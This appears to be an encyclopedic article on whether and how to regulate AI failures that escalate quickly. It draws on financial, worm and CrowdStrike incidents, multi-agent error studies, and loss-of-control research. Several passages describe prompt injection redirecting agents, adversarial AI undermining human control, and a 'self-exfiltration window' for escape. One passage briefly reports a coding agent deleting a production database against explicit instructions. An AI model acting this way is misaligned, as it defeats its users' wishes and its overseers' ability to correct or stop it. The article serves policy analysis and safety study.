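# Whether and how to regulate advanced AI failures that could escalate quickly

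## What makes an AI failure hard to stop in time

Some failures of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could spread or worsen faster than companies, regulators and courts normally act. Researchers and governments disagree about how likely such failures are and whether they call for special rules, such as compulsory testing before release or a legal power to order a system shut down. The disagreement predates the 2026 incidents with AI agents that made it more pressing. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States government to plan for time-sensitive threats from AI as it plans for pandemics and terrorism, without waiting to learn exactly what form the threat would take.

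The debate centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models handle many kinds of task, from summarising a contract to writing computer code. Developers train them on enormous quantities of data instead of programming each behaviour by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this means developers often cannot explain a model's behaviour or show that a particular failure will not happen.

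When a frontier model only answers questions, a person usually reads the answer before it has any effect. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps, using software, accounts or other tools, without that review. It might read a mailbox, change a database and then pay an invoice. If it misreads its instructions at the third step, it may act on the mistake forty times before anyone looks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says agent failures can do more damage because people have "fewer chances to intervene". Many of these mistakes stay small, but the difficult cases escalate, meaning that the failure's reach or severity grows after it begins.

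### Failure and misuse

A failure occurs when an AI system does something harmful that nobody intended. In misuse, a person intends the harm and uses an AI system to cause it, as when a criminal uses a model to write malicious software. A company can respond to misuse by closing the criminal's account, and the police can look for the criminal. After a failure, there may be no offender to find, and the customer whose agent has gone wrong may be the last to notice, so somebody has to locate and stop the system itself.

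Prompt injection starts as misuse, but it looks much like a failure to the people who must stop it. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or a database, and an agent reads them during its ordinary work, then acts against its user's wishes. The people responding see a trusted agent, run from a legitimate account, doing something its owner never asked for.

A few failures could also resist being stopped. In a loss of control, human oversight fails to constrain an AI system acting on its own. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidental cases from adversarial ones. In an accidental case, many agents might compete for the same resource faster than people can supervise them. In an adversarial case, an AI system works to undermine human control. Neither case requires anyone to intend harm. The accidental spiral should stop once someone breaks the connection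 between the systems, but an adversarial system may adapt to whatever the responders try.

### Speed, reach and reversibility

AI failures differ in how fast harm grows, how far it can spread and whether anyone can undo it. A failure can have one of these properties without the others, though discussions of dangerous failures often conflate them. For example, an agent that corrupts every file in a sealed test environment within a minute acts very fast, but the harm can't spread beyond that environment, and an engineer can restore the files from a backup.

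A failure can also affect many people without escalating quickly. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, though the figure does not establish that the chatbot caused them. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses the figure to illustrate a "standing condition", an ongoing harm across a large population with no clear beginning. Such a harm may well deserve regulation, but responding a few hours sooner would change little.

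Finally, some harm is permanent from the start and doesn't grow. If an agent deletes the only copy of an archive, the damage is done before any alarm could sound, so even the fastest emergency procedure can't help. Only preventing the deletion or keeping a backup would avoid the loss.

Regulators have begun to make the same distinctions. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, lists separate characteristics that contribute to a large-scale risk, including dependence on how widely people use the model, "high velocity" (the risk may materialise too fast for countermeasures) and difficulty of reversal. Gomez and colleagues likewise ask separately about severity, spread across borders and irreversibility when testing whether an incident needs international coordination. They also divide reversal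 into four stages: containing the incident, regaining control, restoring the technical systems and restoring the affected society. A hospital might complete the third stage by repairing its records in a day, but still be unable to undo the treatment patients received because of the wrong records.

Delay is most expensive where the properties coincide, so that harm grows quickly, has far to go and cannot be reversed afterwards.

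### Where the response time goes

Response time is the time from the start of a failure until the failure stops, including the period before anyone knows something is wrong. It consists of detection, decision and execution.

Software can detect failures very quickly. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions against safety rules while the agent works, and measures delays step by step within the agent's run. As *AIR* points out, these delays are not comparable to the time needed to detect and contain a breach in conventional computer security, which often spans days to months. *AIR*'s clock starts when an action triggers a rule, so it leaves out the time a failure runs before any rule catches it. Models with open weights, whose files anyone can download and run and the developer cannot recall, may also operate with no monitoring at all.

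After an alarm, someone has to decide whether it is real, who has the authority to act, and whether stopping the system would do more damage than letting it run. Gruetzemacher treats verification as a separate stage between detection and response, and warns that some losses of control could unfold faster than human decision cycles. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an idea of what a careful decision involves: a written assessment with competing explanations, a level of confidence for each conclusion, the remaining disagreements, and a record of who decided and when. These steps are sensible, but they take time. An agreed trigger, meaning the evidence or event that permits or requires emergency action, would leave responders less to debate. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani,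 Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response.

Execution is the act of stopping the failure. A safety framework from the chip maker NVIDIA, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), mentions reducing access to a model, rolling it back to an earlier version and withdrawing it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can plausibly do these things fast, but a power or water operator has a harder job. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, calls for responders to isolate the faulty component, fall back on manual operation, preserve evidence and coordinate with suppliers, all while keeping the service running. Poor coordination can let a chain of failures continue. Gruetzemacher notes that responders who block a failure but lift the block before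 removing the cause are back where they started.

### The arithmetic of delay

A simple model shows why these hours can matter so much. Let H0 be the harm at the start of a failure, T the response time and d the doubling time, meaning the time in which the harm doubles. The harm when the failure stops is then

H(T) = H0 × 2^(T/d)

As an illustration, suppose a faulty agent has corrupted the records of 100 customers and the number doubles every 12 hours. After 48 hours, the number has doubled four times, to 1,600 customers. After 108 hours, it has doubled nine times, to 51,200. Responding at 108 hours instead of 48 takes a little over twice as long, but the damage is 32 times as large.

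How much the harm multiplies before a response takes effect depends only on the ratio of the response time to the harm's doubling time. If harm doubles every six hours, it would reach 256 times its initial level by the time a 48-hour response took effect. So it makes little sense to call a procedure fast or slow without some idea of how quickly the failure it is meant to catch would grow.

T is the sum of the times taken for detection, decision and execution, so a delay in one multiplies the effect of delays in the others. In the example, saving 12 hours in any of the three halves the final harm. Speed in one part cannot make up for slowness in another. An alarm that sounds within a second achieves little if a committee then deliberates for four days, because those four days alone multiply the harm by 256.

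The same formula also gives the time available for a response. If society will accept at most M times the initial harm, and the harm doubles every d hours, the response must finish within d × log2(M) hours. For a tenfold increase, that is about 40 hours if the harm doubles every 12 hours, and about three hours and 20 minutes if it doubles every hour. A procedure that needs two days to produce an order to stop would be too slow in both cases.

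Exponential growth stops when a failure runs out of new targets. If the company in the example has only 20,000 customers, the failure would reach all of them after about 92 hours under the formula, so the figure of 51,200 is impossible. In practice, growth would slow before then as untouched records became scarce. Because the agent's reach caps the harm, restricting what the agent can access is another way to limit it. The cap also means that a quicker response can still come too late to help. With a doubling time of ten minutes, the failure would reach every customer in about an hour and a quarter, and cutting the response time from 48 hours to 24 would save none of them.

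The other limit is that harm may grow linearly, by the same amount in each period, instead of doubling. The harm added by a delay is then only proportional to the delay's length. The table compares the two patterns, with the linear harm growing by H0 every 12 hours.

| Response time | Harm if it doubles every 12 hours | Harm if it grows by H0 every 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 2 × H0 | 2 × H0 |
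| 24 hours | 4 × H0 | 3 × H0 |
| 48 hours | 16 × H0 | 5 × H0 |
| 72 hours | 64 × H0 | 7 × H0 |
| 108 hours | 512 × H0 | 10 × H0 |

Ordinary investigation and enforcement may be enough when harm grows linearly, depending on how fast it grows. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that users of the chatbot Grok were producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak of one episode. This was misuse rather than an AI failure, but the same arithmetic applies to both. At a constant 6,700 an hour, users would produce about 320,000 images in 48 hours and 720,000 in 108 hours. Few people would call a delay of several days acceptable, even though the growth is linear.

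In the table, the two patterns are identical after 12 hours and still close after 24. Responders with patchy early reports may therefore be unable to tell which kind of failure they face until it is no longer easy to stop.

### Duties before harm and payment after it

The law can address such failures through advance regulation or liability. Advance regulation imposes duties before harm occurs, such as testing a model or meeting a security standard. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has occurred.

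Liability also influences conduct before a failure, so it differs from advance regulation less sharply than the definitions suggest. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, and perhaps to build a reliable means of stopping its own agents. The strength of that incentive is contested. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Kolt (2024) argued that AI developers do not bear the cost of harm spread thinly across society and so have little incentive to install adequate safeguards. Tracing a failure to the responsible company can also be hard when several agents interact. Liability cannot halt a failure in progress, since a court normally awards damages long after T has run out. Advance regulation can act on several terms of the model. Testing may prevent the failure, limits on an agent's permissions lower the ceiling, and a duty to monitor shortens the time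 to detection. Regulation also imposes costs whether or not the failure would have happened.

The evidence does not settle whether fast failures need special rules or whether liability and existing law can handle them. Experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed. Gomez and colleagues offer a narrower test for when authorities should be told of an incident before anyone has confirmed harm. It requires that the time to intervene is short, that severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and that no single party is in a position to see both the danger and its results. Most everyday AI errors would not meet these conditions.

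The other question is which rules could work in time, and someone who answers yes to the first question can still be pessimistic about this one. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer whose model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure has up to two days after learning of the model's involvement to send its first report. At the illustrative doubling time of 12 hours, the harm could grow sixteenfold in those two days, and the report would not by itself stop it.

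## How failures spread between connected systems

How quickly a failure grows depends largely on how it spreads between systems. It can spread because automated systems react to one another, because software copies itself, because many users depend on one product, or because AI agents pass errors and instructions to other agents. The last route is new, but the other three have caused well-documented accidents in finance and computing, some of which investigators have reconstructed almost second by second.

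### Automated systems that react to one another

Trading programs respond to prices and volumes, which come largely from other trading programs. The programs can therefore form a feedback loop that none of their owners designed, as happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index, so its price follows the US stock market as a whole. The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the joint report on the crash by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

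High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. At one point they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to the regulators' report, as excerpted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The reselling raised the trading volume, which the fund's program used to set how much it sold. For example, if 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 900 in the next. If reselling lifts the total to 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though no new buyer has appeared.

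By 2:45:28, buy orders for the E-mini had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. Duffy (2010), the head of the exchange's parent company, testified to the US Senate that the final price drop, of more than 1%, took about half a second. An automatic safeguard then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, about 13 minutes after the fund began selling, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

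The pause covered only the E-mini, and the selling had already reached individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. The exchange's safeguard didn't depend on anyone understanding the cause, which took far longer to work out than the recovery took. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) gives 30 September as the release date of the regulators' full findings.

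Researchers still argue about how much the fund's sale contributed. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. They and the other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. So the crash didn't require any program to malfunction, and testing each program alone might have found nothing wrong.

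The loss at Knight Capital, a large US broker, on 1 August 2012 started with a malfunction. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm installed new code on the system that sent its customers' orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on. When orders arrived with the switch set, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran the old function. It kept sending orders because engineers had moved the counter that tracked when an order was complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but the server never received this information.

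Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for over half of the trading as the price moved by more than 10%.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the error. Nobody acted on them, since staff did not generally read such messages. After the opening, senior employees saw huge positions building up, but they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old function on those servers too. No automatic limit stopped the orders, and they continued until Knight itself stopped sending them.

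Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent such failures. The SEC had adopted the rule in November 2010, requiring brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certification under it five months before the loss. The SEC's order finding that Knight had broken the rule came more than 14 months after the loss.

### Software that copies itself

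A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without help from a user. Every newly infected machine starts searching for others, so the worm spreads faster as it grows, until it begins to run out of targets. Releasing a worm is misuse, but defenders face the same timing problem as they would with a failure.

The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software. An infected machine picked an internet address at random, sent it a single 404-byte packet and moved on to another address without waiting for a reply. Any vulnerable machine that received the packet began doing the same. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had to wait for a reply from each address it tried, and the number of machines it infected took about 37 minutes to double. Slammer's number at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer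 Worm* (2003), an early analysis by the researchers who tracked it.

At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in about two minutes and 20 seconds. The real worm slowed down after about three minutes because its own traffic was clogging the network. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes and infected at least 75,000. It carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone disrupted cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights.

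Slammer stopped spreading because it ran short of bandwidth and then of machines to infect, not because of any human decision. Many network operators began blocking its packets within an hour, which is quick for people, but by then the worm had long since infected almost every machine it could. The blocking relieved the congestion but did not reduce the number of infections. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automated defences could respond to a worm this fast. The most useful human action had come months earlier, when Microsoft published a fix for the flaw, but many owners had not installed it.

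Slammer was also unusually easy to block. It used a channel that carried little other important traffic, so operators could close it with little disruption. The researchers warned that if the worm had used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm.

### Many users of one product

If millions of people rely on one supplier, a single faulty update can affect them all at once, without the failure passing from one victim to the next.

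CrowdStrike sells security software that watches business computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, it sent an update to customers' Windows machines. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update required 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st place. The update checked for a particular value there, so the software tried to read data that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

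CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the update had affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (2024), but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals.

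Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but a technician had to repair each crashed computer by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, based on scans of their internet-facing systems before, during and after the event. Most of the affected services (58.1%) came back within six hours, but 7.8% were out for more than 48 hours. The scans couldn't show what happened to patients, although some of the disrupted services plainly mattered to them, such as fetal monitoring and access to medical records. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

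The doubling model from the previous section does not describe this failure well, because nearly all of the harm came in one burst. Withdrawing the update faster would have helped only the machines that had not yet received it. Sending it to fewer machines at first would have helped much more. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company already released new versions of its main software in stages, but sent this type of update to everyone at once. It has since introduced stages for these updates too, with a pause after each to look for problems.

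Businesses that build products on the same AI model have a similar dependence. If the developer changes the model for the worse, every product built on it may get worse at the same time. An attack that works against one product may also work against the others. A fault in the model could be much harder to notice than a crash, however. A model that has begun to misjudge one insurance claim in a thousand might run for weeks before anyone notices. Staged release would then help only if someone checked how good the model's decisions were at each stage, as well as whether the software was running.

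### Agents that pass on errors and instructions

Developers often split a task among several agents. One may gather information, another write a report from it and a third act on the report. If the first agent gets something wrong, its mistake reaches the second as ordinary text, mixed in with correct statements. The second may correct the mistake, leave it out or repeat it. If it repeats the mistake, the third receives it from a source that looks reliable and may act on it. Malicious instructions can spread the same way. An agent that follows a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in the material it reads, may copy that instruction into its messages to other agents.

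Experiments suggest that errors don't always grow as they pass from one agent to the next. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of two or three agents on subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers broke the answers into individual claims and scored how far the claims lacked factual support, from 0 (fully supported) to 1. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. However, factual accuracy, which they measured separately, fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The later agents removed unsupported claims, but the answers also lost a little correct information.

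In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how planted errors affect the accuracy of groups of AI agents. They arranged the agents in six ways, including a simple chain, a vote and a debate, and gave them questions that required combining facts from several documents. They ran each question with and without the planted error, using three Qwen models of different sizes. When the error was in material that all the agents shared, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

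A simple equation that Jamshidi and colleagues use to model their chains helps to explain the gap. Let h(i) be the error score of the i-th agent, a the share of the previous agent's error that survives, and c the error that comes from the original material. Leaving out random variation,

h(i) = a × h(i−1) + c

If a is less than 1, the score settles at c / (1 − a), however high it started. Suppose half of each agent's error survives (a = 0.5) and the original material adds 0.1 each time (c = 0.1). Over a long chain, the score approaches 0.2, even if the first agent scored 0.9. The chain filters out most of one agent's own mistake, but it can't filter out an error in the original material because every agent takes that error in again.

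The equation describes a chain in which each agent has one successor. An agent that sends messages to many others can spread an error even if most of them reject it. If it messages five agents and each has a 30% chance of accepting the error, an average of 1.5 agents will accept it. If each of those messages five more, the error keeps spreading until few new agents are left to reach. With two recipients instead of five, the average is 0.6 and the error dies out. Which agents exchange messages can therefore matter as much as how reliably each agent rejects errors. In Yu and colleagues' tests, an older 14-billion-parameter model was vulnerable, as was the smaller of the two newer Qwen models. An error in the shared material cut the older model's accuracy from 38% to 8% when the agents worked as a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% when they worked in rounds of feedback.

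Greater capability did not guarantee safety. The largest of the three models gave the most correct answers when nothing was wrong, but lost 21 to 33 points when the shared material contained an error.

Finding the faulty agent was difficult but worthwhile. When the researchers disabled one agent, looking for unusual changes in each agent's behaviour identified the culprit 43% of the time. Their method, which allows for changes inherited from earlier agents, identified it 77% of the time. In a separate test, restoring the original instructions of the one agent that the method picked out raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of a healthy group. A similar method could have helped Knight's engineers, who mistakenly changed the seven servers that were working.

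These experiments differ greatly from an emergency. The agents answered questions and did not move money or change files, the groups were small, and other AI models did much of the scoring. Jamshidi and colleagues also chose subjects that models know well. An agent can use its training to correct a wrong date for the fall of Rome, but not to check whether a customer asked for a refund. Yu and colleagues chose when to plant an error, so their results don't show how often errors arise by themselves. Neither experiment gives a doubling time to compare with Slammer's 8.5 seconds.

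### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation of failures like these in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex: their parts can affect each other in ways that operators did not expect and can't quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, with so little slack between steps that a problem spreads before anyone can step in. Small faults that would be harmless separately can then combine into a disaster. By "normal" Perrow meant that accidents are built into the system, not that they are frequent.

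Knight Capital's failure fits Perrow's account well. An obsolete function, a reused switch, a relocated counter and a missed server did no harm until they combined, and the staff then misread the problem and made it worse. Perrow also warned that safety devices can add complexity and cause accidents themselves, and CrowdStrike's security software is an example.

The main objection to Perrow's argument is that many complex, tightly coupled systems run safely for decades. In the late 1980s, Todd La Porte and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control, an electricity grid and US Navy aircraft carriers, which by his reasoning should have had more serious accidents than they did. The researchers credited constant training, backup for people and equipment, and a habit of letting whoever knew most take charge in a crisis, regardless of rank. Perrow's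 critics add that complexity and coupling are hard to measure, so analysts may be tempted to call a system complex only after it has failed.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both views on the American nuclear arsenal. He found a series of dangerous near misses in the records, and organisations that had been slow to learn from them. He concluded that Perrow's account fitted better than the optimists' did, even though there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation. A long run without disaster may reflect good management, luck or both.

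The computing cases offer evidence for both sides of the debate over regulation. The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented Knight's loss, and a staged release would have contained CrowdStrike's failure. Both are ordinary precautions, but precautions often look obvious only afterwards. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It took steps to prevent that particular mistake from recurring but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, and ten months later one of them did.

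Reliable organisations also depend on experience that AI developers have had little time to gain. Air traffic controllers work with equipment and procedures that change slowly, and they can study decades of accidents and near misses. A company using AI agents may replace the underlying model several times a year, and some of what its staff learned about the old model's mistakes will no longer apply.

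### How far AI agents resemble these cases

AI agents are at least as hard to understand as the systems Perrow had in mind. Knight's engineers could, in principle, read the old code and see exactly what it would do, but the developers of a frontier model often can't do the equivalent. A group of agents can also be tightly coupled if each acts on the previous one's work without waiting for a person.

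AI agents are easier to reach than the computers Slammer infected because they take instructions in ordinary language. Slammer needed a specific flaw in one product, and installing Microsoft's patch removed it. An agent has to read e-mails, web pages and documents to do its work, and no single fix separates the harmful instructions in them from the rest. Blocking those channels would make agents safer but would also stop them from doing most of their work.

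Other differences make AI agents less alarming. A machine infected with Slammer sent about 4,000 packets a second in the early stages, whereas an agent typically takes seconds or minutes per step. A frontier model is also often hundreds of gigabytes and needs specialised computers to run, so it can't copy itself around the internet the way Slammer's 404-byte packet could. However, a malicious instruction is short and can pass between agents that already have a model to run on. How fast it spreads would depend on how often the agents exchange messages.

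Agents may also catch each other's mistakes, as they did in the experiment by Jamshidi and colleagues, whereas a Windows machine had no way to detect the fault in CrowdStrike's file. But the experiment used three different models. If every agent runs on the same model, an agent checking another's work may be prone to the same mistake.

The flash crash needed thousands of participants trading in connected markets. Many AI agents have no contact with other agents, and a company that uses one to draft letters can keep it isolated. The comparison with the flash crash becomes stronger as companies let their agents buy from, negotiate with and take requests from other companies' agents. No single company can then see the whole feedback loop, just as the mutual fund could not see what its sales would set off.

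Unlike Slammer's victims, a developer that runs a model on its own computers can roll it back for every user at once, without a technician visiting each machine. This doesn't work for open-weight models. Rolling back a model also doesn't undo what agents have already done with it, just as withdrawing CrowdStrike's update didn't restart the computers that had crashed. If the developer has to switch the model off altogether, the hospitals and businesses that depend on it all lose it at the same moment.

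## Loss of control and AI that speeds up AI research

The flash crash ended with an automatic pause, Knight's losses ended when the firm cut off its own orders, and Slammer's spread ended when it ran short of machines to infect. If people lose control of an AI system, they may have no equivalent way to stop it, or only one that itself does enormous damage. Loss-of-control scenarios generally involve AI systems more capable than today's. How soon such systems arrive depends partly on whether AI can speed up AI research, so the two subjects are often discussed together.

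### Three definitions of loss of control

The broadest definition comes from the research institute RAND. Somani and colleagues apply the term to situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Their definition doesn't require that control be hard to restore. If an agent running part of a power grid ignored its operators for an hour and caused a huge blackout, that could count, even if unplugging one cable then restored control.

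The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, under which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible", so the grid agent would not qualify. The previous edition (2025) required "no clear path to regaining control", which left unclear whether an extremely costly recovery counted. The 2026 report also sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that their control weakens.

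Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no definition of loss of control that policymakers could readily use and instead proposed three degrees of it. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction. They set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national emergencies.

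The choice of definition could matter a lot in law. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. That is arguably a loss of control under the EU's Code of Practice, which covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model, but not under the international report's definition. A shutdown power based on the EU wording might be available for quite ordinary mistakes, while one that required proof that regaining control was already extremely costly would become available only after the best time to act had passed.

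### Twelve scenarios from 130 works

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies to see what researchers have in mind when they discuss loss of control. They looked for passages that narrated the events leading to an outcome or argued in detail how an AI system could cause it. Forty of the scenarios they found fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 described the outcome precisely enough for the team to estimate its economic cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two involve failures of critical infrastructure and two involve engineered pandemics. The others are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation.

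The team placed the scenarios on two dimensions, severity and persistence. Severity means how many people a scenario affects and how badly. Persistence means how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, including preventing the AI system from doing more damage and halting any process it has already started. It doesn't include repairing the damage afterwards. Persistence is therefore closely related to the execution part of response time and is the more useful dimension for judging emergency measures.

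The results provide almost no information about it, because the team used economic cost as a stand-in for severity and, for lack of better data, used the same figure for persistence. Every scenario therefore lies on a diagonal line, with the most damaging ones rated the hardest to interrupt. But CrowdStrike's faulty update did enormous damage, and the company still withdrew it quickly.

The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, more than 20 times the threshold for bounded loss of control. None describes a deviation, although responders would probably face many deviations before anything worse.

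### Costly cases and impossible cases

Gruetzemacher treats the two halves of the 2026 report's definition as different problems. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need a plan to contain the system, remove the threat and recover. If it would be impossible, a response plan wouldn't help, and governments can only try to prevent the situation. He suggests blocking the ways a system could become unstoppable. For example, hardware could prevent an autonomous machine from acting without cryptographic authorisation, and power stations could have physical controls that only people can operate. Such measures might make it possible to regain control where it otherwise would not be, though still at extreme cost.

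A case could also move in the other direction during a single incident. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period when a highly capable system has begun to operate independently but still depends on computers and networks that people can identify. Once the system has established itself in enough other places, switching off those computers no longer stops it. He doesn't estimate how long the window would last, so it is unknown whether a 48-hour response would be fast enough. Responders might not be able to tell whether they had acted in time, since a system that has spread could look the same to them as one that has not.

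Some losses of control would be slow. In what Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", society comes to depend on AI over several years while people lose the skills to manage without it. Emergency powers would be poorly suited to this, and ordinary legislation would have time to work if lawmakers recognised the problem.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, severe loss of control requires an AI system that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity. The report, published in February 2026, judged that agents could not yet operate alone for long enough to cause such a loss of control. But it noted that the length of the tasks they could complete had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) puts the doubling time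 since 2024 at about three months. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How AI research could accelerate itself

If AI systems can do AI research, better systems can do more and better research, which can then produce even better systems. Chan and colleagues call this acceleration an "intelligence explosion" when it compresses years of progress into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

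Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, though they say the number could be ten times higher or lower. They estimate that the computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. They divide this by 500,000, roughly the number of tokens that models used in one set of research tasks on runs of up to eight hours, about a researcher's working day. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's systems.

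A standard equation from the economics of innovation shows when such a workforce would make progress accelerate. Let A be the level of AI software and R the research effort that goes into improving it. Leaving out a constant,

growth rate of A = A^(−β) × R^λ

The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate unless research effort increases. The exponent λ measures how much additional effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the growth rate, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work.

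When people do the research, R depends on how many of them companies can hire. When AI does all of it, R may rise in proportion to A. For example, if new software runs twice as efficiently, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

The feedback is strong enough to speed up growth as A rises only if the ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research effort, is greater than 1. If the ratio equals 1, A grows at a constant percentage rate. If it is less than 1, growth slows down, even though AI is doing all the research.

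Chan and colleagues use estimates by Ho and Whitfill, which are based on historical data from three areas of AI research. The central estimates of the ratio range from 1.2 to 1.9. Across the three areas, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, a difference of 0.39, so each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. The table starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the efficiency of training software, and compares this case with two others.

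| Doubling of A | λ exceeds β by 0.39 | λ equals β | β exceeds λ by 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.9 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 7.7 months |
| Fourth | 2.0 months | 4.5 months | 10.1 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 13.3 months |
| Total | about 14 months | 22.5 months | 41.5 months |

In the accelerating case, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half, so a year of today's progress would take about five weeks. Taken literally, the equation makes A infinite after about 19 months, which can't happen. Chan and colleagues accept that the ratio must fall below 1 at some point, because computers have physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

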